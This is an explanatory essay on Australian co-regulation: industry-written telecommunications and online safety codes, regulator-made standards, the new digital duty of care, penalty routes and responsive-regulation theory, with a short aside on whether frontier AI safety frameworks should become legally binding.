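# What Happens When Industry-Written Safety Codes Become Legally Enforceable

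## How an industry-written code becomes law

Under co-regulation, an industry writes its own rules of conduct and a public regulator approves and enforces them. Once the regulator approves the rules, they bind every company in that part of the industry, including those that did not help write them. Australia has regulated telecommunications this way since the late 1990s and online safety since 2023. In 2026 it moved to replace the main codes in both sectors with rules written by the regulator or Parliament.

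The Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code sets out how Australia's phone and internet companies must treat their customers. The companies' trade association, now called the Australian Telecommunications Alliance, is responsible for the text. The sector's regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), accepted the current version in 2019. In May 2025 the association submitted a rewrite. The national consumer body, the ombudsman who handles customers' complaints and the competition regulator all withheld their support, according to the Parliamentary Library's digest of the *Telecommunications Amendment (Enhancing Consumer Safeguards) Bill 2025*. ACMA had to decide whether the draft protected customers well enough to become enforceable. If it did not, ACMA could write the rules itself.

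### Four kinds of rule

Several instruments can cover the same conduct, and their names are a poor guide to how they work. The more useful questions are who writes the text, who can refuse it and who can punish a breach.

With a voluntary code, the industry does all of this itself. Some dating services in Australia have signed one, and a committee formed by the industry enforces it. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, has no power over the code, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards* page.

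A registered code also starts as an industry draft, but a regulator can reject it. If the regulator accepts the draft, the code applies to the whole section of the industry, and the law provides penalties for companies that ignore it.

The regulator makes industry standards, despite their name. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) distinguishes them from the technical standards that standards-making bodies produce. Industry standards are legislation, which the regulator tables in Parliament.

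A statutory duty of care is broader than any of these. Parliament imposes a general obligation and leaves companies to work out what it requires. The Australian Government's *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* describes the duty for online services as one to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable online harms. If the regulator thinks a company's steps fell short, a court decides whether they did.

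| Instrument | Who writes the text | Who can refuse it | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | Industry | Nobody outside the industry | Only the industry's own body |
| Registered code | Industry associations | The regulator | A court, but under the two-step route only after the company disobeys a direction to comply |
| Industry standard | The regulator | Industry cannot; the regulator tables it in Parliament | A court, from the first breach |
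| Statutory duty of care | Parliament | Neither industry nor the regulator | A court, from the first breach |

The punishment in the last column is a civil penalty, a fine that a court imposes without a criminal conviction. The regulator investigates and brings the case.

### The telecommunications procedure

Part 6 of the Telecommunications Act 1997 contains the older of Australia's two procedures. ACMA's *Guide to developing and varying telecommunications codes for registration* (2015) explains it step by step for industry associations. The guide starts from Parliament's stated intention that regulation should make "the greatest practicable use of industry self-regulation".

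An association can draft a code unprompted or at the request of ACMA, which can ask for one under section 118 if it considers a code necessary or convenient to protect the community or to deal with the industry's conduct. ACMA's staff will give advice during drafting, but that advice does not commit ACMA to accepting the code.

A code's wording matters because ACMA can only act against a company that has clearly broken a rule. In the guide's example, a rule that suppliers "should" deliver bills in a timely manner is unenforceable, but a rule that they "must" issue a bill within 10 working days of the end of the billing period is enforceable. Readers can check any industry code the same way, and a regulator can enforce very little of a code full of "should" and "may".

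The association, not ACMA, also runs the consultation. It must invite comments from the public and the companies the code will cover, and consult the competition regulator, the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman and consumer representatives. It must also consult the Information Commissioner if the code deals with customers' personal information. When the association applies for registration, it gives ACMA evidence that it invited comments and considered the replies.

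ACMA then applies the test in section 117. If a code deals with matters "of substantial relevance to the community", ACMA must be satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards". The code need only deal with other matters in an appropriate manner. ACMA judges this by weighing the public interest against the burden on companies. It considers how many people are likely to benefit, how many of them are householders or small businesses, and the companies' legitimate business interests. It also considers whether the code fits with existing law, whether the rules are enforceable, whether the association dealt with the substantive objections, and how complaints and monitoring will work.

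"Appropriate" is a fairly loose standard. If a code satisfies section 117, ACMA must enter it on the public register it keeps under section 136, even if ACMA would have written a better one. ACMA can later remove all or part of a code from the register under section 122A.

The regulator also has a backstop power to write the rule itself. ACMA can make an industry standard if the association does not produce the code that ACMA requested or produces one that fails the test, or if a code already on the register turns out to be deficient. One of ACMA's standards, the Telecommunications (Financial Hardship) Industry Standard 2024, requires providers to have payment assistance policies for their customers.

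### The online safety procedure

Part 9, Division 7 of Australia's *Online Safety Act 2021* follows the same procedure. All the current online codes came about this way, but the procedure may not last much longer. Parliament passed a digital duty of care in November 2026 (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026), and the law firm Mallesons (2026), writing about the draft Bill, expected the new regime to replace the codes and standards.

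The Act divides the online industry into eight sections, including social media, search engines, app stores, hosting and internet access. In section 137, Parliament states its preference for bodies representing each industry section to write the codes for it. Section 137 also gave the Commissioner a target of having a registered code for each industry section within six months of the Division's commencement, or a standard within twelve.

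The process starts when the Commissioner sends an association a written request under section 141. The association gets at least 120 days, and the request can include interim targets, such as a preliminary draft within 60 days. If part of the online industry has no association, section 141A lets the Commissioner publish a notice inviting one to form. If none forms within the stated period, which must be at least 60 days, the Commissioner can write a standard instead.

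Section 140 then requires two consultations, one with the public and one with companies in that section of the industry, each lasting at least 30 days. The association must consider the submissions, and the Commissioner must have been consulted while the code was being developed. The registration test uses almost the same words as the telecommunications test, including "appropriate community safeguards".

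The two Acts differ at the next step. ACMA must register a code that passes, while the Commissioner "may" register it. On paper, this gives the online regulator slightly more room to hold out for a better text, although most of the argument will still be about the community safeguards test.

The backstop is also more detailed. Under section 145 the Commissioner can make a standard if any of these things happens:

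- the association does not comply with the request;
- the draft lacks appropriate community safeguards on a matter that the request specified;
- the association misses one of the interim targets;
- the association complies, but the Commissioner refuses to register the code.

Once a code has been on the register for 180 days, the Commissioner can also ask the association to fix deficiencies by a set date, and can write a standard if the association does not fix them adequately. A code is deficient if it is "not operating to provide appropriate community safeguards", so a code that seemed adequate when it was registered can still prove deficient in use.

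The Commissioner can make a standard only if it is necessary or convenient for protecting the community or regulating the industry adequately, and the public gets at least 30 days to comment on the draft. The Minister can also direct the Commissioner on how to use this power. If a standard conflicts with a code, the standard takes priority under section 150.

By March 2026 this procedure had produced fifteen codes and two standards. The standards cover the most harmful material, such as child sexual exploitation and pro-terror content, on two broad groups of services. One group includes messaging, email, gaming and dating services. The other is a catch-all for websites, apps, file storage and tools that generate content with AI.

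### Two routes to a penalty

Suppose a phone company is subject to the 10-day billing rule and sends its bills after 20 days. If the rule is in a registered code, ACMA can issue a formal warning under section 122 of the Telecommunications Act. Under section 121, it can also direct the company to comply with the code. If the company then starts billing on time, the matter ends there. ACMA can seek a civil penalty if the company disobeys the direction, but not for the late bills themselves.

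The Australian Government (2025) complained that this two-step route obliged ACMA to issue a direction first "no matter how significant the breach". In August 2025 the government introduced a Bill to remove the first step for telecommunications codes, and the House of Representatives passed it in May 2026.

Online codes work the same way under different section numbers. The Commissioner can warn a company under section 144 or direct it to comply under section 143(1), and the penalty in section 143(2) applies if the company disobeys the direction. The company can challenge the direction through an internal review or before the Administrative Review Tribunal. These steps take time, and a company that corrects its conduct before disobeying a direction pays no penalty.

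Section 146 of the Online Safety Act requires companies to comply with an industry standard and makes any breach subject to a penalty, so the regulator does not have to issue a direction first. If the 10-day billing rule were in a standard, ACMA could take the company to court over the first batch of late bills.

The route also affects other remedies. eSafety can ask a court for an injunction when a company breaches a standard or a direction, but not when it breaches only a code. The Federal Court can order a provider to stop offering a service in Australia if the provider has broken a civil penalty provision at least twice in 12 months and the service poses a significant safety risk. A code breach that never led to a direction does not count towards the two breaches.

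eSafety does have softer tools for both codes and standards. It can accept an enforceable undertaking, which is a promise that a court can order the company to keep, and its guidance describes a graduated approach that may begin with an informal request. In practice, then, a company that breaches a standard may still get a chance to put things right. The difference is that the regulator chooses whether to give it one.

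An association whose weak code is refused loses control of the text, and its members lose the protection of the first step. That should give associations a strong reason to write an acceptable code, provided that companies believe the regulator will use the backstop.

### How large the penalty can be

Australian federal law expresses most fines in penalty units, so that a change in the value of one unit changes every fine at once. Sections 143 and 146 of the Online Safety Act each set a maximum of 30,000 units. For a corporation, the court can go up to five times the maximum for an individual. eSafety put the value of a unit at A$330 in December 2025, which gives:

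30,000 units × 5 × A$330 = A$49.5 million

The later figure of A$54.6 million comes from the same sum with a dearer unit. The number of units and the multiplier make 150,000 units between them, and A$54.6 million divided by 150,000 is A$364:

30,000 units × 5 × A$364 = A$54.6 million

The law adjusts the unit for inflation every three years, and an adjustment was due in July 2026. The new value of A$364 also fits the A$109 million maximum that Mallesons reported for the draft duty of care, since 300,000 units come to A$109.2 million.

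A much larger increase came earlier. Until December 2024 the maximum penalty for breaching an online standard was 500 units, or A$825,000 for a corporation with the unit at A$330. The Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024*, best known for barring under-16s from holding social media accounts, raised it sixtyfold to 30,000 units. The Act set the same maximum for disobeying a direction to comply with a code, including new directions under codes already on the register. Companies that had agreed to a code's wording under the old penalties therefore faced the new ones with no change to the text. The maximum applies to each contravention, and a court can order much less.

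### Frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models have also started to write rules for themselves, called frontier safety frameworks. The risks covered usually include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and models that act outside their developers' control. For each risk, the developer describes a dangerous level of ability, the tests that would detect it, and the safeguards it promises to have in place before going further. Without legal force, a framework is much like a voluntary code, except that it covers only the company that wrote it. The developer can rewrite it and judges its own compliance. The promises matter most when a model is nearly ready and a competitor is close behind, which is also when the developer is most tempted to break them. That is the main reason people ask whether frameworks should be legally binding. The main worry on the other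 side is that a company facing penalties for broken promises will make fewer of them, or write "should" instead of "must".

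## The case for letting industry write the rules

Defenders of industry codes accept that companies are tempted to write weak promises. Communications Alliance (2020), now the Australian Telecommunications Alliance, agreed with a government paper that asking an industry to write its own consumer protections involves an "inherent tension", but called this a necessary trade-off.

The argument for letting industry write the rules has four premises. Companies know their systems better than officials do. They follow rules they helped to write, because those rules are workable. They can revise a code faster than Parliament can amend a statute. And the regulator's power to refuse a draft and write the rules itself gives them a reason to draft properly. The regulator's power matters most, because a company's knowledge does little for its customers if the company has no reason to use it for them.

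### What companies know

Some of the best evidence comes from drug factories. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), an influential book on business regulation, compares two kinds of inspection at an American company's Australian subsidiary. Three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. An American executive explained that employees were told to answer only the questions government inspectors asked, whereas the company's own inspectors could ask anyone anything.

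Company inspectors could also run checks that officials could not. One manager who suspected that laboratory staff were recording every sample as full strength could slip weak samples into the routine tests to find out. These examples are about inspection, not drafting, but someone with that access would also have a better idea of which rules would catch cheating.

In telecommunications, Communications Alliance complained about a standard that required mobile providers to send price alerts to customers roaming overseas. After providers introduced flat daily rates and plans that worked abroad, the standard still required alerts with prices that did not match those plans, and at each border even when the price had not changed. Grahame Lynch of the trade newsletter CommsDay gave a newer example in an editorial reprinted in TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026). Telecommunications companies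 must have specialist organisations validate their domestic violence policies, but according to Lynch many of those organisations have little interest in auditing phone companies.

Ayres and Braithwaite raised the main objection themselves, that companies may be more capable of regulating their own conduct but are not necessarily more willing. Left alone, a company will fix problems that cost it money and some that don't, and will commonly ignore the rest. Australia's competition regulator found "fundamental shortcomings" in one of the industry's drafts of the telecommunications consumer code, according to the Consumer Action Law Centre's *‘The Telco Code has run its course and failed to deliver’*. The companies presumably knew how their own sales and billing systems worked when they wrote the draft, so the shortcomings probably didn't come from a lack of knowledge.

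A simpler way for regulators to learn what companies know is to ask them. Communications Alliance itself said that early consultation with industry leads to better standards. The industry replies that officials often consult badly. The Internet Association of Australia, which represents small and medium-sized internet providers, said that recent consultations had sometimes allowed only one or two weeks for comments on key changes. That is a fair complaint, but longer consultations would fix it without letting industry write the rules.

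### Rules that companies will follow

Ayres and Braithwaite borrowed an argument about workable rules from the economists Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser. A company that thinks only about money will comply if:

cost of complying < chance of detection × cost if detected

When a regulator tightens a rule, the cost of complying rises steeply while the expected penalty for breaking the rule stays roughly the same. The companies that still comply are safer than before, but more companies decide to risk the penalty. Beyond some point, a stricter rule makes the overall result worse. Drafters who know what compliance costs are better able to stop before that point.

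How people respond to orders also depends on who gives them. Ayres and Braithwaite quoted construction workers who resented correction by a safety engineer but accepted much blunter criticism from a fellow worker. They warned that regulators who rely mostly on punishment create a business culture of resistance, in which companies look for loopholes and the state writes ever more specific rules to close them.

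Communications Alliance compared two sets of rules in its own sector. Companies had complied well with the code's requirement to give customers a short, comparable summary of each plan, but in 2020 ACMA found that several large providers had breached ACMA's own rules on keeping customers connected during the move to the national broadband network. This is weak evidence that companies comply better with rules the industry writes. Producing a summary is far easier than moving a household to a new network without losing its service, and the companies might have broken the connection rules whoever wrote them.

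It is also unclear who has consented to a code. The code covers hundreds of providers, some with one or two staff, and most of them did not help write it. In ACCAN's *TCP Code must be scrapped* (2025), consumer advocates said ACMA had acknowledged that the code did not necessarily represent the industry it would affect. Even among companies that followed the process closely, many considered the final version heavily onerous, according to the Internet Association of Australia, and Lynch reported that the satellite company Starlink thought it the most onerous framework it had met anywhere. The associations can answer that companies will tolerate an onerous rule if they had a say in it. That may be true, but nobody has tested it by comparing how companies respond to the same rule when industry writes it and when a regulator does.

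### Speed

Ayres and Braithwaite observed that legal institutions, which are built to last, adapt less readily than businesses. A law that applies to everyone is hard to change quickly because its drafters must consider every circumstance it might cover. Braithwaite wrote in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990) that regulators have to rely on persuasion in industries where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. Communications Alliance said that companies are the first to notice a new problem in the market and can amend an existing code without needless changes to their systems.

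Recent delays cast some doubt on this premise. The industry opened public consultation on its new consumer code in May 2023, but in March 2026 it still had no version that ACMA was willing to register. Derek Wilding, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), pointed to a similar delay in broadcasting. ACMA signalled in 2022 that it wanted changes to the commercial television code and rejected the industry's new version in 2025, and the old code was still in force in April 2026.

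Communications Alliance admitted that drafting by committee can take longer than drafting by one regulator, but blamed much of the delay on how the process was run. Its members had to satisfy ACMA's staff and then the Authority's members, who did not always agree with the staff. Government and consumer representatives often could not make decisions in the meeting. Communications Alliance's *Proposed Regulatory Reform Package* (2023) recommended agreed timeframes, early statements of what ACMA expected, and more authority for ACMA's staff to give reliable feedback.

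Those changes might have helped, but codes should be compared with the regulator's standards as well as with statutes. While the industry was rewriting its code, ACMA introduced a standard on domestic, family and sexual violence and extended another on network outages, with both changes starting in mid-2025. The consumer code covers much more than either standard, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, writing a code may well be faster than passing a statute but slower than having ACMA set a standard.

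### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite thought both sides were partly right in the old argument over whether companies obey only when they fear punishment or respond better to persuasion. Some executives weigh whether obeying is in their interest, but most follow the law most of the time because it is the law, and the same person may do either on different days. Regulators who rely on persuasion alone invite calculating executives to cheat, but constant punishment turns well-meaning ones into opponents.

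They started from the political scientist John Scholz's model of regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both sides do better by cooperating than by fighting, but each is tempted to take advantage of the other. Tit-for-tat is often the best strategy. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and cooperates again once the company reforms.

The enforcement pyramid adds more steps. In the book's example, a regulator begins with persuasion and then sends a warning letter. If the company still does not comply, the regulator imposes a civil penalty, then brings a criminal prosecution, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it permanently. The layers narrow towards the top because the regulator should need each one less often than the one below.

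The intermediate steps matter because a single drastic punishment is not a believable threat. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will rarely use it, and the station knows this. Without intermediate steps, a company can also profit by breaking the rule, waiting for the regulator to notice and then negotiating.

A second pyramid applies to a whole industry. Its lowest level is self-regulation, followed by enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. The levels above that are rules written by the state, first with discretionary punishment and then with mandatory punishment. A registered code fits somewhere near the bottom, and an industry standard is one level higher. Governments should tell an industry that they prefer the lower levels but are willing to move up.

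The theory predicts that an association expecting the regulator to take over will write a better code and press its members to follow it, since one company's misconduct could make them all lose control of the rules. It also predicts that the more severe the available sanctions are, the less often the regulator will need them. Penalties should be rare but not absent. Ayres and Braithwaite thought an agency might gain a great deal from one famous case in which it forced a powerful company to submit.

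Braithwaite first presented this theory as tentative, and the evidence for it was suggestive at best. A study of 96 Australian agencies had found a cluster, including the Reserve Bank and the broadcasting regulator, with enormous powers that they almost never used, but the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals. Braithwaite's later summary, *Responsive regulation*, cites newer supporting studies, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. It adds that business will capture the regulator unless a third party, such as a consumer group, takes part.

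### Does the threat work?

The 2012 version of the consumer code is the best evidence for the backstop. Complaints about phone companies had been rising when ACMA opened an inquiry in 2010. The industry then substantially rewrote the code, and by 2013–14 complaints to the ombudsman had fallen to their lowest level in six years. The ombudsman partly credited recent co-regulatory initiatives. Complaints can fall for other reasons, but this sequence is what the theory predicts.

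Communications Alliance also said that ACMA's influence begins long before a formal refusal. ACMA's staff negotiated individual words, and the industry made significant changes to the 2019 code because ACMA would not have registered it otherwise. After the refusal in October 2025, the industry changed "should" to "must" in its next draft and removed references to "best endeavours". ACMA (2025) described even the draft it had refused as "a marked improvement" on the existing code.

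But ACMA was slow to carry out its threat. In the Fair Call Coalition's *Self-regulation for telcos clearly not working* (2025), consumer groups described documents released under freedom of information law. These show that ACMA was already worried about the code's progress in May 2023 and had signalled a need for direct regulation. It refused the draft only after more than two years. In 2020, Communications Alliance had argued that ACMA needed no new powers because it rarely used its existing ones to request codes, set deadlines or demand corrections. A critic could argue that this is also why drafts were slow to improve.

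Enforcement under the telecommunications design also matches the pyramid poorly. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to be able to escalate against a company that exploits their patience, but under the two-step route to a penalty, a company that has not yet received a direction can break a code without being penalised. Communications Alliance defended this route as "graduated compliance", but by 2023 it had changed its position and asked for consumer codes to be directly enforceable. This leaves a narrower and stronger case for codes, in which industry writes the text and a company can face a penalty for its first breach.

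### Losing the codes in 2026

ACMA (2026) announced in March that it would replace the telecommunications consumer code with a standard. Luke Coleman, the Alliance's chief executive, promised to work constructively with the regulator and pointed out that complaints to the ombudsman had fallen below 60,000 a year, across 42 million mobile and broadband services.

The Internet Association of Australia was more openly disappointed. It said that critics had misunderstood the code, which was never voluntary and would soon have become directly enforceable under the Bill then before Parliament. It added that some of the failures ACMA cited, such as network outages and failed emergency calls, were already directly regulated, so they were hardly evidence against codes. This is the associations' best point about the decision, but ACMA also cited poor selling practices, which the code did govern. In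 a later update, the Internet Association of Australia (2026) said it feared that a standard would take too little account of how networks operate.

Lynch argued that the code had never been self-regulation in any meaningful sense. Only two of the seven members of the steering committee for its first review, in the early 2010s, came from industry. The term "self-regulation" is indeed misleading. But if officials and consumer advocates did so much of the steering, the change of author should matter less than the associations fear. Lynch also called the move largely a "relabelling exercise", but still worried that small providers would struggle with the cost of compliance and leave the market, reducing customers' choice.

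The online industry has defended its codes more briefly. DIGI, whose founding members include Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok (DIGI, 2024), was one of five associations that drafted the codes on material unsuitable for children. When eSafety registered the last of these codes in September 2025, the associations presented them as proof of what industry and government could achieve together in a joint statement, *Australia’s digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes* (2025). A few months later the government was consulting on a duty of care to replace the codes. The Department of Infrastructure's *Digital Duty of Care summary of consultation outcomes* (2026) records broad support for the duty, including from industry, which thought it could make regulation simpler and more certain. The department also heard requests for a transition of at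 least 12 months, during which compliance with the codes would count as compliance with the duty.

### What would count against this view

The premise that industry has better information would be weaker if industry drafts left out protections that regulators and consumer groups had already requested, because the drafters would have the knowledge but be using it to benefit companies. It would also be weaker if regulators' own standards proved no harder to apply than industry codes.

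The consent argument depends on whether companies obey industry codes better than regulators' standards with similar requirements. Frequent breaches by the large companies whose associations drafted the codes would especially weaken it, since those companies cannot say that outsiders imposed the rules. The claim that industry works faster fails if regulators regularly finish and amend standards sooner than associations revise codes of similar scope.

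The timing of improvements to a draft matters more than their size in judging whether the threat of refusal works as a backstop. Associations that expect the regulator to refuse a weak draft have reason to submit a strong one the first time. If they improve weak drafts only after a refusal, the threat is not working during drafting, and the public waits years while the industry learns how little the regulator will accept.

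Penalty counts need the most care. Penalties should be rare if the pyramid is working, but they would also be rare if companies had stopped fearing the regulator. Companies' behavior after a warning or a direction can distinguish the two. If most of them reform and stay reformed, persuasion is working. If the same companies keep breaking the same rules and the regulator keeps sending warnings, it is not escalating to tougher sanctions as the pyramid requires.

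## The case for rules written by a regulator or Parliament

Five years before it refused the industry's code, ACMA (2020) told a government review that the regulator should write the essential protections for phone and internet customers and enforce them directly. It argued that co-regulation suits markets where products are similar and the public interest is low or moderate. ACMA described the market in 1997, when Parliament designed the system, as a single company selling voice calls. By 2019 there were more than 1,400 providers, many selling bundles that customers found hard to compare, and few people could manage without a connection.

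By early 2025 the sector's other watchdogs agreed. The Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman considered the industry's draft code unsuitable for registration and wanted ACMA to start urgently on a standard if the draft did not improve (TIO, 2025). The competition regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), saw "no alternative" to direct regulation, meaning binding rules that ACMA writes itself (ACCC, *Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code review*, 2025).

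The public campaign came from the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet customers. In March 2025 it joined the Fair Call Coalition, a group of financial counsellors, legal centres and consumer organisations, and called on ACMA to reject the code. "The fox is guarding the henhouse", its chief executive said in ACCAN's *Time to scrap 'consumer protections' rules which do not protect consumers*. ACMA refused the draft that October, after almost 30 months of consultation by ACCAN's count (ACCAN, 2025). The coalition kept pressing until ACMA gave up on the code.

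Critics of industry-written codes argue that companies tend to write weak rules because they benefit from them, that negotiating a draft takes years, and that industry associations do not represent customers or even all providers. They add that a rule does not deter anyone if the first breach carries no penalty.

### The conflict of interest

The consumer body ACCAN argued in its *TCP Code Discussion Paper* (2023) that government should draft telecommunications consumer protections because its role is to advance the public interest. In its *Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code Review 2024* (2025), ACCAN blamed the code's failings on the conflict of interest in letting industry draft protections against its own conduct.

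Sales commissions are a good test of industry-written rules, since a rule that prevents bad sales also costs companies revenue. The ACCC wanted a ban on incentive-based selling. The industry's draft allowed it if the incentive schemes promoted responsible selling, and suggested that companies could claw back commission on bad sales. The ombudsman doubted that this would change much. If an agent earns A$50 a sale and the company catches one bad sale in ten, ten bad sales still earn the agent A$450 after the clawback. The draft also let companies reward agents for good customer feedback, but the ombudsman pointed out that many people are happy with a sale until they discover what they have bought.

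Weak drafting is what you would expect from a drafter with a conflict of interest, but it does not prove a motive. The ombudsman would not endorse a ban because it could not judge the effect on jobs and business practices. ACCC (2020) is more awkward for the critics, because it called the existing code "a high quality industry code of conduct" that offered significantly more protection than codes in other industries. The ACCC then thought the bigger problem was that companies did not follow the code. By 2025 it said the code had failed to protect customers adequately in around 20 years of use. The conflict-of-interest argument is probably stronger for rules that directly affect sales than for the code as a whole.

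ACCAN saw the same conflict in Communications Compliance, the body that checks whether providers follow the code. Its chair, chief executive and industry director had all worked for telecommunications companies or their associations, and only one director represented consumers. Under the draft, it would have assessed the claims of about 1,600 providers a year, with no power to reject a provider's plan for fixing its failings.

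The critics would leave some subjects to industry. ACMA saw a continuing role for codes on how networks connect, and TIO (2020) considered self-regulation effective for technical matters that require companies to cooperate. Companies have less to gain from a weak rule on these subjects, because a call that fails between two networks is a problem for both.

### Delay and representation

In mid-2023 ACMA gave the industry six months to show significant progress or face direct regulation, according to iTnews' *Telcos failing consumers, face regulation*. In February 2025 the ombudsman complained that protections ACMA had called for in 2023, such as rules on payment methods, were still missing, though it accepted that the association might not be to blame for the delay. By contrast, ACMA's standard on domestic and family violence, though a smaller task, took effect less than a year after the communications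 minister ordered it in October 2024.

Consumer groups also doubted that taking part was worth the effort. ACCAN described an imbalance of power between industry and consumers, and said its own stakeholders had begun to question why it was still involved. Twenty-two groups left the review, according to the Fair Call Coalition. The industry association had to consider the groups' views but did not have to accept them. A regulator can also ignore submissions, but it earns nothing from a bad sale, and Parliament can overturn its standards.

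The associations do not represent every provider either. The ACCC described small companies that operate outside the industry's scheme, deliberately target vulnerable customers, and then close and reopen under a new name with the same directors. Having a regulator or Parliament write the rules would not stop them, so ACMA and the ACCC also asked for controls on who can enter the market. The regulator would then at least know who was selling and could shut out repeat offenders.

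### Rules without an immediate penalty

The ACCC said in 2020 that an industry-written code, the two-step route and low penalties together gave companies "very few incentives" to comply. The maximum penalty was then A$250,000.

A case that the ACCC brought under general consumer law shows how small a A$250,000 fine is next to the revenue a large phone company can have at stake. Telstra, the country's largest, had billed about 72,000 customers for other companies' premium services without proper consent. In 2018 it paid A$10 million in penalties and refunded about A$9.3 million. It had earned about A$61.7 million in commissions on such services, although some of that must have come from customers who wanted them.

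The government's 2025 Bill proposed to remove the two-step route and raise the maximum penalty to A$10 million. The ACCC said that these changes would resolve two of its key concerns, but that better enforcement could not make up for a badly written rule. It gave the example of staff training. The draft code set out in detail which policies a provider must have and when its staff must be trained. If sales staff then ignored their training when dealing with customers, ACMA could act only if the provider had skipped one of the listed steps. The ACCC wanted the code to require good results for customers as well as good procedures.

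Changing who writes the rules may not be enough to transform the industry. Parliament wrote Australia's general consumer law, which already bans misleading and unconscionable selling, and the ACCC can take a company to court under it without issuing a direction first. Courts have imposed penalties of A$50 million on Telstra and A$100 million on Optus, its main rival, over sales practices. Yet the ACCC found companies repeating the same kinds of misconduct, and in 2020 it was "not persuaded" that more rules or stronger powers would be enough by themselves. It blamed the lack of a consistent culture of compliance.

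### A general duty with codes underneath

Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of the ACCC, made the online safety version of this argument after the government appointed her to review the Online Safety Act. In *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, Rickard (2024) agreed with defenders of industry codes that companies know their own services best. But she recommended a single duty of care, which would make companies legally responsible for preventing harms, because new harms appear faster than anyone can list them and the companies see them first.

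Codes would fill in the detail where companies needed it, for example on how to carry out a risk assessment. eSafety would write them. It could start a code in response to poor practice or a request from industry, and it would consult companies, academics and civil society on the text. Members of Parliament would then have 15 sitting days to move to overturn the code.

Rickard argued that eSafety should draft the codes because this would be faster and would save the associations time and money. Elsewhere in the review she wrote that platforms' incentives do not always align with safety, because sensational content keeps people online and advertisers pay for their attention, but she did not base her case against industry drafting on this. She therefore reached the same conclusion as ACCAN, but for different reasons that were less hostile to industry.

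Rickard's recommendation 9 also ruled out safe harbours, which protect a company that follows an approved code even if harm results. She was concerned that a code starts to go out of date as soon as the regulator makes it. If following the code were a complete defence, companies would have little reason to adopt better methods discovered later. A company whose new method might breach the code could ask eSafety to approve it. eSafety could also enforce the duty before finishing a code. Rickard pointed to Britain, where Parliament had replaced a proposed single duty with several narrower ones, and the regulator's work on detailed codes for each had added significant time.

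The British example also counts against Rickard's argument, because a regulator wrote those slow codes. She admitted that Australia's codes could also multiply until eSafety could not keep them current, and she relied on consultation and regular review to prevent this. She said work on the existing industry codes should continue so that they were not wasted, with transitional arrangements to keep users protected while the law changed.

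In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Government Response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* fully supported the duty of care but supported recommendation 9 only "in principle", a category the government uses when it agrees with the aim but may prefer another method or need more time. The government said that "rules made by Government" might support the duty, subject to scrutiny by Parliament. That wording leaves room for a minister to write the rules instead of eSafety. The government's comment on the recommendation did not mention safe harbours. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act seven months later.

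### Vague duties and lawful speech

A phone company that must send a bill within 10 working days knows whether it has complied, but an online service that must take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm may not know until a court decides. Rickard's position on safe harbours adds to the uncertainty for companies, because a company could follow every code and still breach the duty. ABC News reported that David Brat, the US ambassador to Australia, objected to the Act's "vaguely defined 'harms'" and said the Act would burden American companies more than their competitors.

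Rickard answered that workplace safety law has long imposed a similar duty on employers and has worked well. That is a reasonable precedent for a vague duty, but less so when the duty affects speech, because an employer who fits an unnecessary guard to a machine wastes its own money, while a platform that removes a lawful post mostly harms the person who wrote it.

This is the basis of the censorship objection. Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, called the law "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. Brat predicted that penalties of up to 5% of global revenue would push platforms to remove lawful speech. The incentive is easy to write down. A platform that cares only about money will remove a doubtful post if:

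chance the post is harmful × cost of leaving a harmful post up > value of keeping the post

One ordinary post is worth very little to a platform, and the platform does not count the loss to the post's author when it removes one. If leaving up a harmful post costs the platform 10 times what an ordinary post is worth to it, the platform will remove anything with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. If the cost rises to 100 times, it will remove anything above 1%, and nearly all the posts it removes near that threshold will be lawful.

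The main reply is that the duty applies to a company's systems and not to each post, so leaving up one harmful post would not normally be a breach. A platform can also reduce harm without deleting anything, by changing what it recommends or who can message a child. Rickard added that abuse also silences people. But her proposed categories of harm included threats to "social cohesion", and a cautious company could easily apply that to heated but lawful political debate. The industry codes leave companies less to guess about, because they cover only illegal and restricted material. Taylor and Brat were making predictions in the week the Act passed, and there is no evidence yet on how platforms will respond to it.

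### When the regulator hesitates

The freedom of information documents that the Fair Call Coalition publicised also give reason to doubt ACMA. When ACMA gave the industry an ultimatum in 2023, it had resolved to write its own rules on sales, credit checks, financial hardship and domestic violence if the industry fell short. In September 2024 it still had serious concerns about the industry's selling rules but kept negotiating. The coalition accused it of having "held the industry's hand". The documents are heavily redacted and the coalition was campaigning at the time, so the reasons for the delay are unclear. ACMA wrote the standards on hardship and domestic violence only after the minister intervened.

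The coalition says ACMA was too patient with the industry, yet it wants ACMA to write the rules. A regulator that is reluctant to refuse a weak draft may also write a weak standard. The coalition's best answer is that ACMA would have one less excuse for delay. While the industry was drafting, ACMA could always wait for the next version. If ACMA writes the rules, it is responsible for any that are missing, and consumer groups and the minister know whom to press.

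## Binding each company to its own safety plan, or leaving the plan voluntary

Every rule described so far binds a whole section of an industry to the same text. Enforced self-regulation would instead bind each company to its own text, and could give legal force to a document like a frontier safety framework. It is the second level of Ayres and Braithwaite's industry-wide pyramid. The criminologist John Braithwaite worked out the design in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), a decade before he co-wrote *Responsive Regulation*.

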